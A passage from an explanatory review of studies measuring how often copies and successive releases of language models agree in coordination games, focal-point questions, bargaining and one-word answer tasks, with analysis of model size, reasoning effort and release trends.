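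Players can avoid deadlock and still never eat. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), from the same researchers, tested newer models that moved in a shuffled order. Five copies of Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of games but never ate a meal. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in *DPBench*, because the philosophers did not move at the same time.

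### When the group can adjust

Copies can settle into different roles when they move repeatedly, but they don't always do so. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and models in groups of 2 to 17. Each player submitted a number, and the group had 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learned by how much.

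Some groups of models were as fast as people or faster, particularly when they learned only the direction of the error. When groups also learned the size of the error, people corrected about 77% of it on average, while models overcorrected, changing their total by about 139% of it. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where most groups swung between totals that were too high and too low because the copies did not take on complementary roles.

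People often solved this problem by leaving the adjusting to others. In groups of 10 to 17 that learned the size of the error, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, but none of the models did.

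## What larger models and longer reasoning change

One model can be more capable than another because it has more parameters or because it reasons for longer before answering. Developers fix the number of parameters before training, but users of some models can choose how much the model reasons for each answer. Both model size and reasoning length could change how often copies of a model agree.

### Size in pure coordination games

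Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to seven Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 13 Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They conclude that scale has a consistent positive effect, but the improvements they cite come from a bargaining game, not from these questions.

Comparing the smallest Llama models with the largest does not isolate the effect of size, because they come from different releases. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter models belong to Llama 3.2, the 8-billion ones to Llama 3 and 3.1, and the 70-billion ones to Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. Qwen 2.5 is a better test because it includes seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in one release.

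Position bias is a problem for both families. A small model that always takes the first of five options would score about 2.3 on average. A larger model that gives one option 60% of its choices and the other four 10% each, whatever their order, would score only 2.0, even though it has a focal point and the small model does not. Small models may well be more prone to position bias, as Li and colleagues found on questions with correct answers, so a score that fell with size could hide a real improvement.

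Ballestero and colleagues' open-ended questions avoid this problem because they have no list. The table shows how often copies agreed and how many different answers each model gave per question in 50 runs when it had to match.

| Model | Picking freely | Trying to match | Gain in points | Different answers when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 27% | 39% | 12 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 35% | 66% | 31 | 3.5 |
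| DeepSeek 70B | 37% | 74% | 37 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 45% | 70% | 25 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37% | 65% | 28 | 3.4 |

When the DeepSeek models were trying to match, their agreement rose by 27 points between 8 and 14 billion parameters, by another 8 points between 14 and 70 billion, and by only 1 more point in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. But DeepSeek made its smaller reasoning models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's output, so the three smaller models in the table probably don't all share the same starting point.

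The two Qwen3 models are a closer comparison, and the larger one agreed less often in both conditions. The 5-point difference in the matching condition is small for an experiment with 12 questions, since a drop in agreement from 100% to 40% on one question would produce it. Sinishaw and colleagues also found no overall trend with size among open-weight models in games with payoff tables.

### The Bargaining Table

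In Aharon and colleagues' work, model size has its clearest effect in the Bargaining Table, a game in which players' interests partly conflict. Each player has a square on a 9 × 9 board, which also holds several discs of stated value. Without communicating, both players assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they both chose receives its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of the disc's value.

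Any complete agreement about the discs is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who changes one assignment turns a match into a penalty. With five discs, the two players can make 1,024 combinations of choices, of which 32 are equilibria. The equilibria assign the discs differently, so each player would like to agree on one that favours them.

An obvious focal rule is to give each disc to the nearest player. On the first board the researchers describe, Blue's square is near two discs worth 3 points each, while Yellow's is near three discs worth 3, 2 and 1. If both follow the rule, they get 6 points each. If Blue claims every disc while Yellow follows the rule, they disagree about Yellow's three discs and each takes a 1.2-point penalty. Blue ends up with 4.8 points and Yellow with −1.2, so Yellow's score falls six times as much as Blue's.

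The researchers had GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B play against human choices from an earlier study by Mizrahi and colleagues, which recruited 93 university students. The table shows the mean payoffs when the models played Blue, averaged over three levels of reasoning.

| Prompt | Human partner, with 20B | Human partner, with 120B | 20B's own payoff | 120B's own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.81 | 32.03 | 28.47 | 28.53 |
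| Cooperative | 18.10 | 32.89 | 29.93 | 29.10 |
| Greedy | 15.00 | 31.51 | 25.25 | 27.32 |
| Saliency | 26.44 | 33.26 | 24.27 | 28.38 |
| All-features | 9.62 | 30.18 | 26.90 | 28.74 |

Under the plain prompt, replacing the smaller model with the larger one raised the human partner's payoff by about 13 points and left the model's own payoff almost unchanged. The scoring rule largely explains this difference. When a model stops claiming a disc that its partner has also claimed, the partner gains the disc's value and avoids a penalty of 20% of that value, for a total gain of 120%. The model only avoids the penalty, so it gains 20%.

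The same rule makes it possible to work out roughly what the larger model did differently, assuming that both models faced the same human choices. Let $x$ be the net value of the additional discs that it correctly conceded, and $y$ the net value of those it gave away although the human had assigned them to the model. The changes in the human's and the model's payoffs are then

$$1.2x - 0.2y = 13.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2x - 1.2y = 0.06$$

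The solution is $x \approx 11.3$ and $y \approx 1.8$. The larger model therefore conceded far more discs that people had claimed, and its small loss from giving away too much cancelled out its own gain.

The larger model also depended less on the prompt. When the researchers told it to maximise its own payoff, its human partner still received 31.51, more than twice what the smaller model's partner received. The smaller model was most generous under the saliency prompt, which in this game advised it to anticipate the other player's moves and prefer discs that player was unlikely to claim. GPT-oss-120B seems to have done something similar without that advice.

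Aharon and colleagues suggest that scaling improves a model's representation of shared salience and of the other player's behaviour. Better arithmetic is another possible explanation. The prompt lists the squares and discs as coordinates, so a small model might use the right rule, assigning each disc to the nearest player, but miscalculate the distances. Asking both models which player is closer to each disc would help separate the two explanations.

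These results are also weak evidence of how often copies of a model agree with each other, because the partner was always a person. The comparison covers only two models, so it cannot show whether the improvement is gradual or whether something other than size caused it.

### More reasoning from the same model

GPT-oss has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, so researchers can change how much a model reasons without changing its weights. Aharon and colleagues expected higher effort to help, because earlier work had found that people coordinate better on focal points when they can think more about the task. But they found no clear evidence that higher effort raised GPT-oss-120B's scores on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, with or without advice added to the prompt.

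One likely reason is that the model often ended its longer arguments by choosing the first option. The model was not told that the lists could differ, so the experiment may underestimate what more effort can do. Repeating it with a model that has been told about the shuffling would be a fairer test.

The Bargaining Table has no such hidden difference, and effort had little effect there either. Under the plain prompt, the combined payoff of the model and its partner was 53.1 at low effort, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high. From low to high effort, the combined payoff rose by 4.4 points under the greedy prompt and changed by less than 1 point under each of the other four. Switching from the smaller model to the larger one raised it by 11 to 22 points, depending on the prompt.

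However, these figures for effort are averaged across the two model sizes. If high effort had raised the combined payoff by 5 points for GPT-oss-120B and lowered it by 5 for GPT-oss-20B, the average would show no effect.

### Calendar years and colours

Two of the Nottingham questions show how reasoning can produce too many candidates. In the first, the options are the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. (A different list elsewhere in the paper omits 1978, which the paper reports as a frequent choice.) When people had to guess a partner's choice, they mostly chose 2000, which is popularly seen as the start of a new millennium and is far from the other four years.

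Many models instead chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. By the principles of Kraus and colleagues, this uniqueness is a good reason to choose it. But few people would notice that 1979 is prime, and even a model that does has to decide whether the only prime is a better choice than the only year in the 2000s.

With the "culture" prompt, GPT-oss-120B at high effort often gave another answer, 1978, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the English league that year. But Forest also won the European Cup in 1979 and 1980, so two copies that both reason about local football could still choose different years.

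The second question offers red, blue, orange, yellow and purple. With the same prompt and effort setting, GPT-oss-120B chose red because it is the club's colour. This odd reasoning may have done no harm, because red is a familiar first choice for other reasons, and a partner who chose it for one of those would still match. An agreement rate depends only on the answers, so obscure reasoning lowers it only when it leads copies to choose different options.

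Aharon and colleagues take these cases as evidence that too much thinking can make coordination worse. But the prompt was partly responsible, because it included an instruction to think about Nottingham. The same football facts might have helped with a partner who really was a local supporter. A few striking explanations can't establish that high effort lowers agreement, and the scores don't clearly change in either direction.

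Reasoning can also fail to reach an answer. When groups of copies played the hidden-target game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Qwen3, a reasoning model, repeatedly reasoned in loops. If a copy was told that the total was too low when it submitted 7 and too high when it submitted 8, it looked for a number between them, without accounting for changes in the other copies' hidden choices. The model often noted in its reasoning that the group was oscillating, but this did not get it out of the loop, a problem the paper calls "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". Repeated feedback created the difficulty, so it may not arise when copies choose only once.

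### Where chain of thought begins to help

*Research update*, an informal, undated note from TBay Labs, reports more favourable results for reasoning in large models. Chain of thought reduced coordination in Llama models with fewer than about 70 billion parameters and increased it in models of about that size or larger. With chain of thought, only models of about 405 billion parameters also did better than in a control condition, which apparently did not ask them to coordinate.

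Together, the two thresholds imply that at 70 billion parameters, models that tried to coordinate without reasoning did worse than the control. Reasoning helped models that were trying to coordinate, but even then they did no better than the control. Suppose copies agree 60% of the time in the control condition, 50% when they try to match without reasoning, and 55% when they reason first. Reasoning adds 5 percentage points, but the copies would have agreed more often by following their habits.

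The thresholds are less precise than they sound. Llama 3.1 has only three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If TBay Labs tested those models, the first change could have occurred anywhere between 8 and 70 billion, and the second anywhere between 70 and 405 billion.

The note's text doesn't include sample sizes or the size of the differences. According to the note, some models reasoned when they were supposed to answer directly, a problem that badly affected DeepSeek V3. This would make the two conditions more alike and could hide part of the effect of reasoning, whether good or bad. TBay Labs left out OpenAI's o1, a model built for extended reasoning, because running the full benchmark on it would have cost too much.

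GPT-4o did slightly better than the control when it tried to coordinate without chain of thought, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its median amount of reasoning in that condition was apparently zero. If the difference is real, an instruction to match can change a model's answer even when the model writes nothing first, which would fit the rise in GPT-4o's agreement that Ballestero and colleagues measured.

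The GPT-oss and Llama results don't necessarily conflict. Aharon and colleagues compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning, while TBay Labs compared reasoning with direct answers. A model could benefit from its first hundred words of reasoning but gain nothing from the next thousand. The tasks and models also differ. GPT-oss was trained to reason before answering, whereas Llama models do so when prompted.

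That difference in training may matter more than size. Ballestero and colleagues tested the ordinary and reasoning versions of Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. When copies of the ordinary version tried to match each other instead of just picking, their agreement fell from 69% to 65%. For the reasoning version, it rose from 59% to 74%. Evidently, a model far smaller than 70 billion parameters can benefit from trying to match if its developers have trained it to reason.

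Among the 16 models, the reasoning models agreed less often than the others when picking freely and about as often when trying to match. Their larger gains in agreement therefore came mostly from a lower starting point. They were also better at choosing different answers when the prompt rewarded that. Reasoning thus seems to make a model less likely to default to its usual answers, which helps when the goal is to differ but doesn't clearly raise agreement when the goal is to match.

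Llama 3.3 70B fits the second TBay Labs threshold poorly. Its copies agreed 68% of the time when just picking an answer and 81% when trying to match, so it beat its baseline at a size where *Research update* found that Llama models did not. Naming a colour or a city may be easier than the tasks TBay Labs used, and Llama 3.3 may be a later release than the models TBay Labs tested. Testing several model sizes from one release on the same questions, with no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning, would show whether the threshold depends on the model or on the task.

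## Model families and successive generations compared

The most direct test of a steady rise in convergence would give every release from GPT-3.5 onwards the same matching game and count how often copies of a model agree. The available studies cover only parts of that range. Some use a matching game but test only two or three releases from a family, while in the study with the most releases, the models are not told to match.

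The evidence is weakest for the oldest models. The results for GPT-4 come from informal notes without counts and from a repeated game in which the two agents exchanged messages. Binder and colleagues measured a gain of −0.05 for GPT-4o on OpenAI's Schelling Point test, but one model's score isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Copies of successive releases

Ballestero and colleagues gave their 12 open-ended questions to an earlier and a later model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The table shows how often copies agreed when they picked freely, when the prompt rewarded matching, and when it rewarded different answers.

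| Model | Picking freely | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71% | 66% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 75% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 77% | 14% |

In each pair, copies of the later model matched more often, by 13 points for Claude, 10 for Gemini and 3 for OpenAI. The OpenAI difference means little, because a 36-point change on one question would produce it. The other two are too large to come from a single question, but they may reflect model tier rather than generation. The earlier models in those pairs, Haiku and Flash, are their developers' smaller, cheaper models, and the later ones belong to a higher tier.

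The Claude and Gemini improvements also have different sources, which the matching column alone does not show. When picking freely, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its copies much more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and trying to match lowered agreement for both models. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with its copies slightly less often than Gemini 2.0 Flash when picking freely, but gained 24 points from trying to match, compared with 9 for the earlier model.

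A more consistent change is that the newer models responded more to the reward. Switching the reward from matching to differing changed agreement by 38 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53 for Claude Sonnet 4, by 33 and 73 for the two Gemini models, and by 35 and 63 for the two OpenAI models. Reasoning probably explains much of the increase for Google and OpenAI, because their newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which were generally better at differing.

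Gemma 3 27B would have ranked first on raw agreement. Its copies agreed 92% of the time when picking freely, 92% when trying to match and 93% when they were supposed to differ.

Some of the differences between releases may also come from temperature, since Ballestero and colleagues ran each model at its default or recommended setting.

### What merged Llama and Qwen scores can reveal

Aharon and colleagues report merged Llama and Qwen scores, which can't show whether agreement rose from one release to the next. A high merged score still gives some information about whether generations agree with each other.

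On the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, the merged Llama answers agreed about 50% of the time, assuming five options per question. About two thirds of the pairs came from different releases. Even if copies always agreed, different releases must have agreed at least 25% of the time, because

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 100\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 25\% = 50\%$$

If copies of the same release agreed only 60% of the time, different releases would have agreed 45% of the time. That rate can't exceed 50%, because different models never agree more often, on average, than copies do. Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 therefore agreed with one another between 25% and 50% of the time, compared with 20% for random choosers.

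The same calculation shows almost nothing about Qwen. Half of its pairs were between copies of the same model, so its score of 2.14 (43% agreement) would be possible even if Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 never agreed.

Position bias also weakens the conclusion about Llama, since successive generations may have inherited a preference for the top of the list rather than a shared focal point.

The question about times of the week is better evidence, because the culture prompt led the models to choose Saturday night almost every time. Their score of 4.74 out of 5 under "coordinate" appears to combine the seven models in the main comparison. If so, two different models agreed at least 94% of the time, though the group includes three Llama releases, two Qwen releases and two sizes of GPT-oss. Models from different generations and developers can match almost every time when a hint points to an obvious answer.

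Aharon and colleagues write that people still did better than models from a single family on the Nottingham "guess" and "coordinate" questions. Their tables only partly support this, since Llama scored higher than people under both instructions and Qwen did under "guess".

The statement may be true of GPT-oss, which those tables omit. When the researchers mixed human and GPT-oss-120B answers in equal parts, the Nottingham "coordinate" score fell by 0.87, from 2.18 to 1.31. A quarter of the pairs in such a mixture are two people, a quarter are two runs of the model, and half are one of each. If $g$ is the model's own score and $c$ is the score for a person paired with the model, then

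$$1.31 = 0.25 \times 2.18 + 0.25g + 0.5c$$

which gives $g = 3.06 - 2c$. If the model matched people only as often as chance would predict ($c = 1$), its own runs also matched at about the chance rate. To beat the human score of 2.18, it would have to match people less than half as often as chance. That could happen if the model consistently preferred options that people avoided, but a human lead seems more likely. The estimate is rough, since an error of 0.1 in the mixed score would shift $g$ by 0.4.

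GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also answered the questions. Aharon and colleagues chart the models' scores but don't discuss whether the later Gemini model matched more often than the earlier one.

### One-word answers from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models over a much longer sequence of releases, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.8. Each model had to answer 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", with one word, usually eight times per prompt. The prompts mentioned no partner, so the answers reflect the models' habits rather than attempts to match a partner's answers.

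Nearly all the models share many of those habits. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the replies. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the replies to "Pick a word".

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how rare the answer is among the other models. Suppose the other models gave $N$ answers in a category, $c$ of them were the same as this one, and the category has $V$ distinct answers. The surprisal, in bits, is

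$$s = -\log_2 \frac{c+1}{N+V}$$

A model's score is the average over all its answers, and a lower score means its answers are more common among other models. Each additional bit halves the typical frequency of its answers, from about 50% at 1 bit to 25% at 2 bits.

This typical frequency can be well below the rate at which two models' answers would match, because rare answers strongly affect the average. For example, if a model answers "oak" nine times out of ten and once names a tree that no other model named, its average is about 1.1 bits. That corresponds to a typical frequency of just under 50%, but its answers would match another model's about 86% of the time.

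The table shows scores from six families, in bits.

| Family | Early release | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 models: 1.20 to 1.57 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00, then Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23, then V4 Pro: 1.81 |

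Answers became more conventional in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families. Claude's answers did too until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of all 105 models, but the trend then partly reversed. Fable 5 scored 1.76, Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, while Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.19 and 1.35. Weaker capabilities can't explain the reversal, since Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 162 on its index of general capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

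Across the six families, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, where −1 would mean every release was more conventional than the one before. However, release order is confounded with model size, as in the step from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.6 Flash. When Parikh compared small models with small ones and flagships with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong 42% of the time. Leaving out Claude strengthened it to −0.40, but Parikh decided to do so after seeing the results. The evidence therefore supports a trend within some families but not a general one.

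The ranking hardly changed when Parikh rescored every model against groups with equal numbers of models from three release periods. Parikh did this because most of the models in the original comparison are recent, which alone might make older models look unusual.

The newer models converged most in categories that already had an obvious answer. In categories where one answer made up at least 80% of replies, the typical frequency of an answer rose from 49% for the oldest model in each family to 72% for the newest. In categories without a clear favourite, it rose only from 13% to 18%.

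Reasoning may account for part of the trend. Parikh turned it off in the 25 models where this was possible, which raised their average score from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. A release that reasons by default could therefore give more conventional answers than an earlier one that doesn't, even if their preferences are similar.

### Agreement with copies and with relatives

Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, while most other models answered cheddar and apple. It averaged only 1.6 different answers per category, so its copies would often match each other even when they failed to match other models.

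DeepSeek's releases changed in the opposite direction. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, but V3.2 did so in only 7. The two releases also had different most common answers in 40 categories, so they would fail to match on those even if each always gave its most common answer. Both come from the same base model, so later training caused the change.

Parikh's tests of partly trained models suggest that surprisal falls most during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. For the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, it fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after this stage, and the remaining stages lowered it only to 2.15. Some of the first drop came from learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared only the most popular candidates in each category, the base model already gave the highest probability to the other models'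 favourite in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning did not raise that share, but it made the model give an existing favourite more reliably.

Some unusual answers carry over from one release to the next. Parikh controlled for how often each model avoided the most common answer and how rare its alternatives tended to be. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model was still a related one, compared with about 43 expected by chance. No single pair stood out, because two models share too few rare answers across the 96 categories for a reliable test.

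Models may find it easier to match when their choices are more conventional. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of models that agreed more often when picking freely also tended to agree more often when trying to match. But a family can become more conventional in one task and less predictable in another, as the GPT models did when Jang and colleagues asked for a random number.

Copies of old and new models are also harder to compare because requesting the same temperature for both doesn't ensure that they use it. Parikh repeated the prompts with a requested temperature of 0, which should have made the answers less varied, but the variety did not change for 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

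### Models from the same period

Models of similar age can differ as much as successive releases do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) records five answers at a temperature of 1 from each of nine models in about 750 strategic scenarios. The share of matching pairs among a model's five answers gives an approximate agreement rate. If four of the five answers are the same, for example, six of the ten pairs match.

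By this calculation, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed about 96% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 92–93% and GPT-5 77–79%. GPT-5 nano agreed more often than the full-size GPT-5, at 83–85%. Copies of DeepSeek V3.2, whose one-word answers were also unusually varied, agreed 62–68% of the time. The copies could agree without trying to match each other, and in some scenarios one action may have been better than the rest.

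The high agreement of one of the newest models looks more like a weakness. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) covers matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each player needs to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, two copies acting as the first player would choose alike half the time, but copies of GPT-6 Luna did so 95–97% of the time. Copies of Qwen3.8 27B agreed 60–77% of the time when answering immediately and 99% when reasoning first. Access to a randomiser lowered GPT-6 Luna's agreement to about half.

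Tests that reward models for matching answers have not included the newest releases. Sinishaw and colleagues used games with payoff tables to test models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the newest models that Aharon and colleagues questioned were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Parikh's study included GPT-6 and Claude 5 models, but only asked them to pick a word.

### Repeated games and shared history

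*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports little variation in coordination among 25 models from seven developers, which played 38 games. Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of only 6% of the average. Among eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, the standard deviation was about 2% of the average. The highest and lowest OpenAI rates must therefore be less than 9 percentage points apart, so any steady rise across these models must be small.

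Affonso's coordination score combines six games, most of which are poor tests of focal points. Four are versions of battle of the sexes and the stag hunt, where payoff differences can guide players' choices. The fifth is matching pennies, in which skilled players should match only half the time. Only the sixth, Focal Point, requires players to find a salient option, and Affonso does not report a separate score for it in the text.

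The players also saw every previous choice, usually over ten rounds. If a partner always chooses the same one of two options, a model that guesses in the first round and then copies the partner will match 95% of the time without finding either option salient. The nine frontier models Affonso tested played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing one option or alternating between two, so their scores measure adaptation to a pattern more than the ability of two copies to find the same answer unaided. The other 16 models played against each other and themselves.

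*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) separates immediate agreement from agreement that develops over time. Groups of agents repeatedly played a game in which pairs chose from ten names. For five models, agents who shared the same list order matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name. These models established a convention within 50 interactions with the shared order, but needed 75 to 129 when each agent had its own order. They all eventually settled on a common name, so measuring only the final outcome would have missed how much the initial agreement depended on the shared list.

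In Affonso's study, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, varying far more than coordination. Among small OpenAI models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash line, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Each company's larger models followed a different pattern from its smaller ones. Among OpenAI's larger models, cooperation fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. In Google's Pro line, it fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

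Two players who both defect have made the same choice, so less cooperation does not necessarily mean less agreement. The first round is the closest to a one-shot game because the players have no history. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.4% of them. At those rates, two copies of Opus 4.6 would always make the same choice, and two copies of GPT-5 Nano would do so at least 95% of the time, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano would match each other 2.4% of the time.

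### Results by study

The table collects the main comparisons. Its scores measure different things, so only the direction of change can be compared across rows.

| Study | Models | Task | Score | Change across releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballestero and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 | Match a copy's open-ended answer | 66%, 79% | Up |
| Ballestero and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro | Match a copy's open-ended answer | 75%, 85% | Up |
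| Ballestero and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini | Match a copy's open-ended answer | 74%, 77% | Little change |
| Aharon and colleagues | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, merged | Match on a multiple-choice question | 2.24 in Amsterdam, 2.50 in Nottingham | Hidden by merging |
| Aharon and colleagues | Qwen 2 and 2.5, merged | Match on a multiple-choice question | 1.92 in Amsterdam, 2.14 in Nottingham | Hidden by merging |
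| Jang and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | Give a random number from 1 to 100 | 60–65%, 2–11% agreement between copies | Down |
| Parikh | GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | Give a one-word answer | 2.06 to 1.24 bits | Closer to other models |
| Parikh | Claude 3 Haiku, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Give a one-word answer | 2.29, 1.00, 1.98 bits | Closer to other models, then further away |
| Parikh | DeepSeek V3-0324, V3.2 | Give the same word in all eight runs | 35 and 7 of 96 categories | Down |
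| Affonso | Eight OpenAI models | Six repeated games | Less than 9 points apart | Little change |
| *Can LLMs coordinate?* | Five models, one per company | Match other models on 75 prompts | 43% | Only one release per family |
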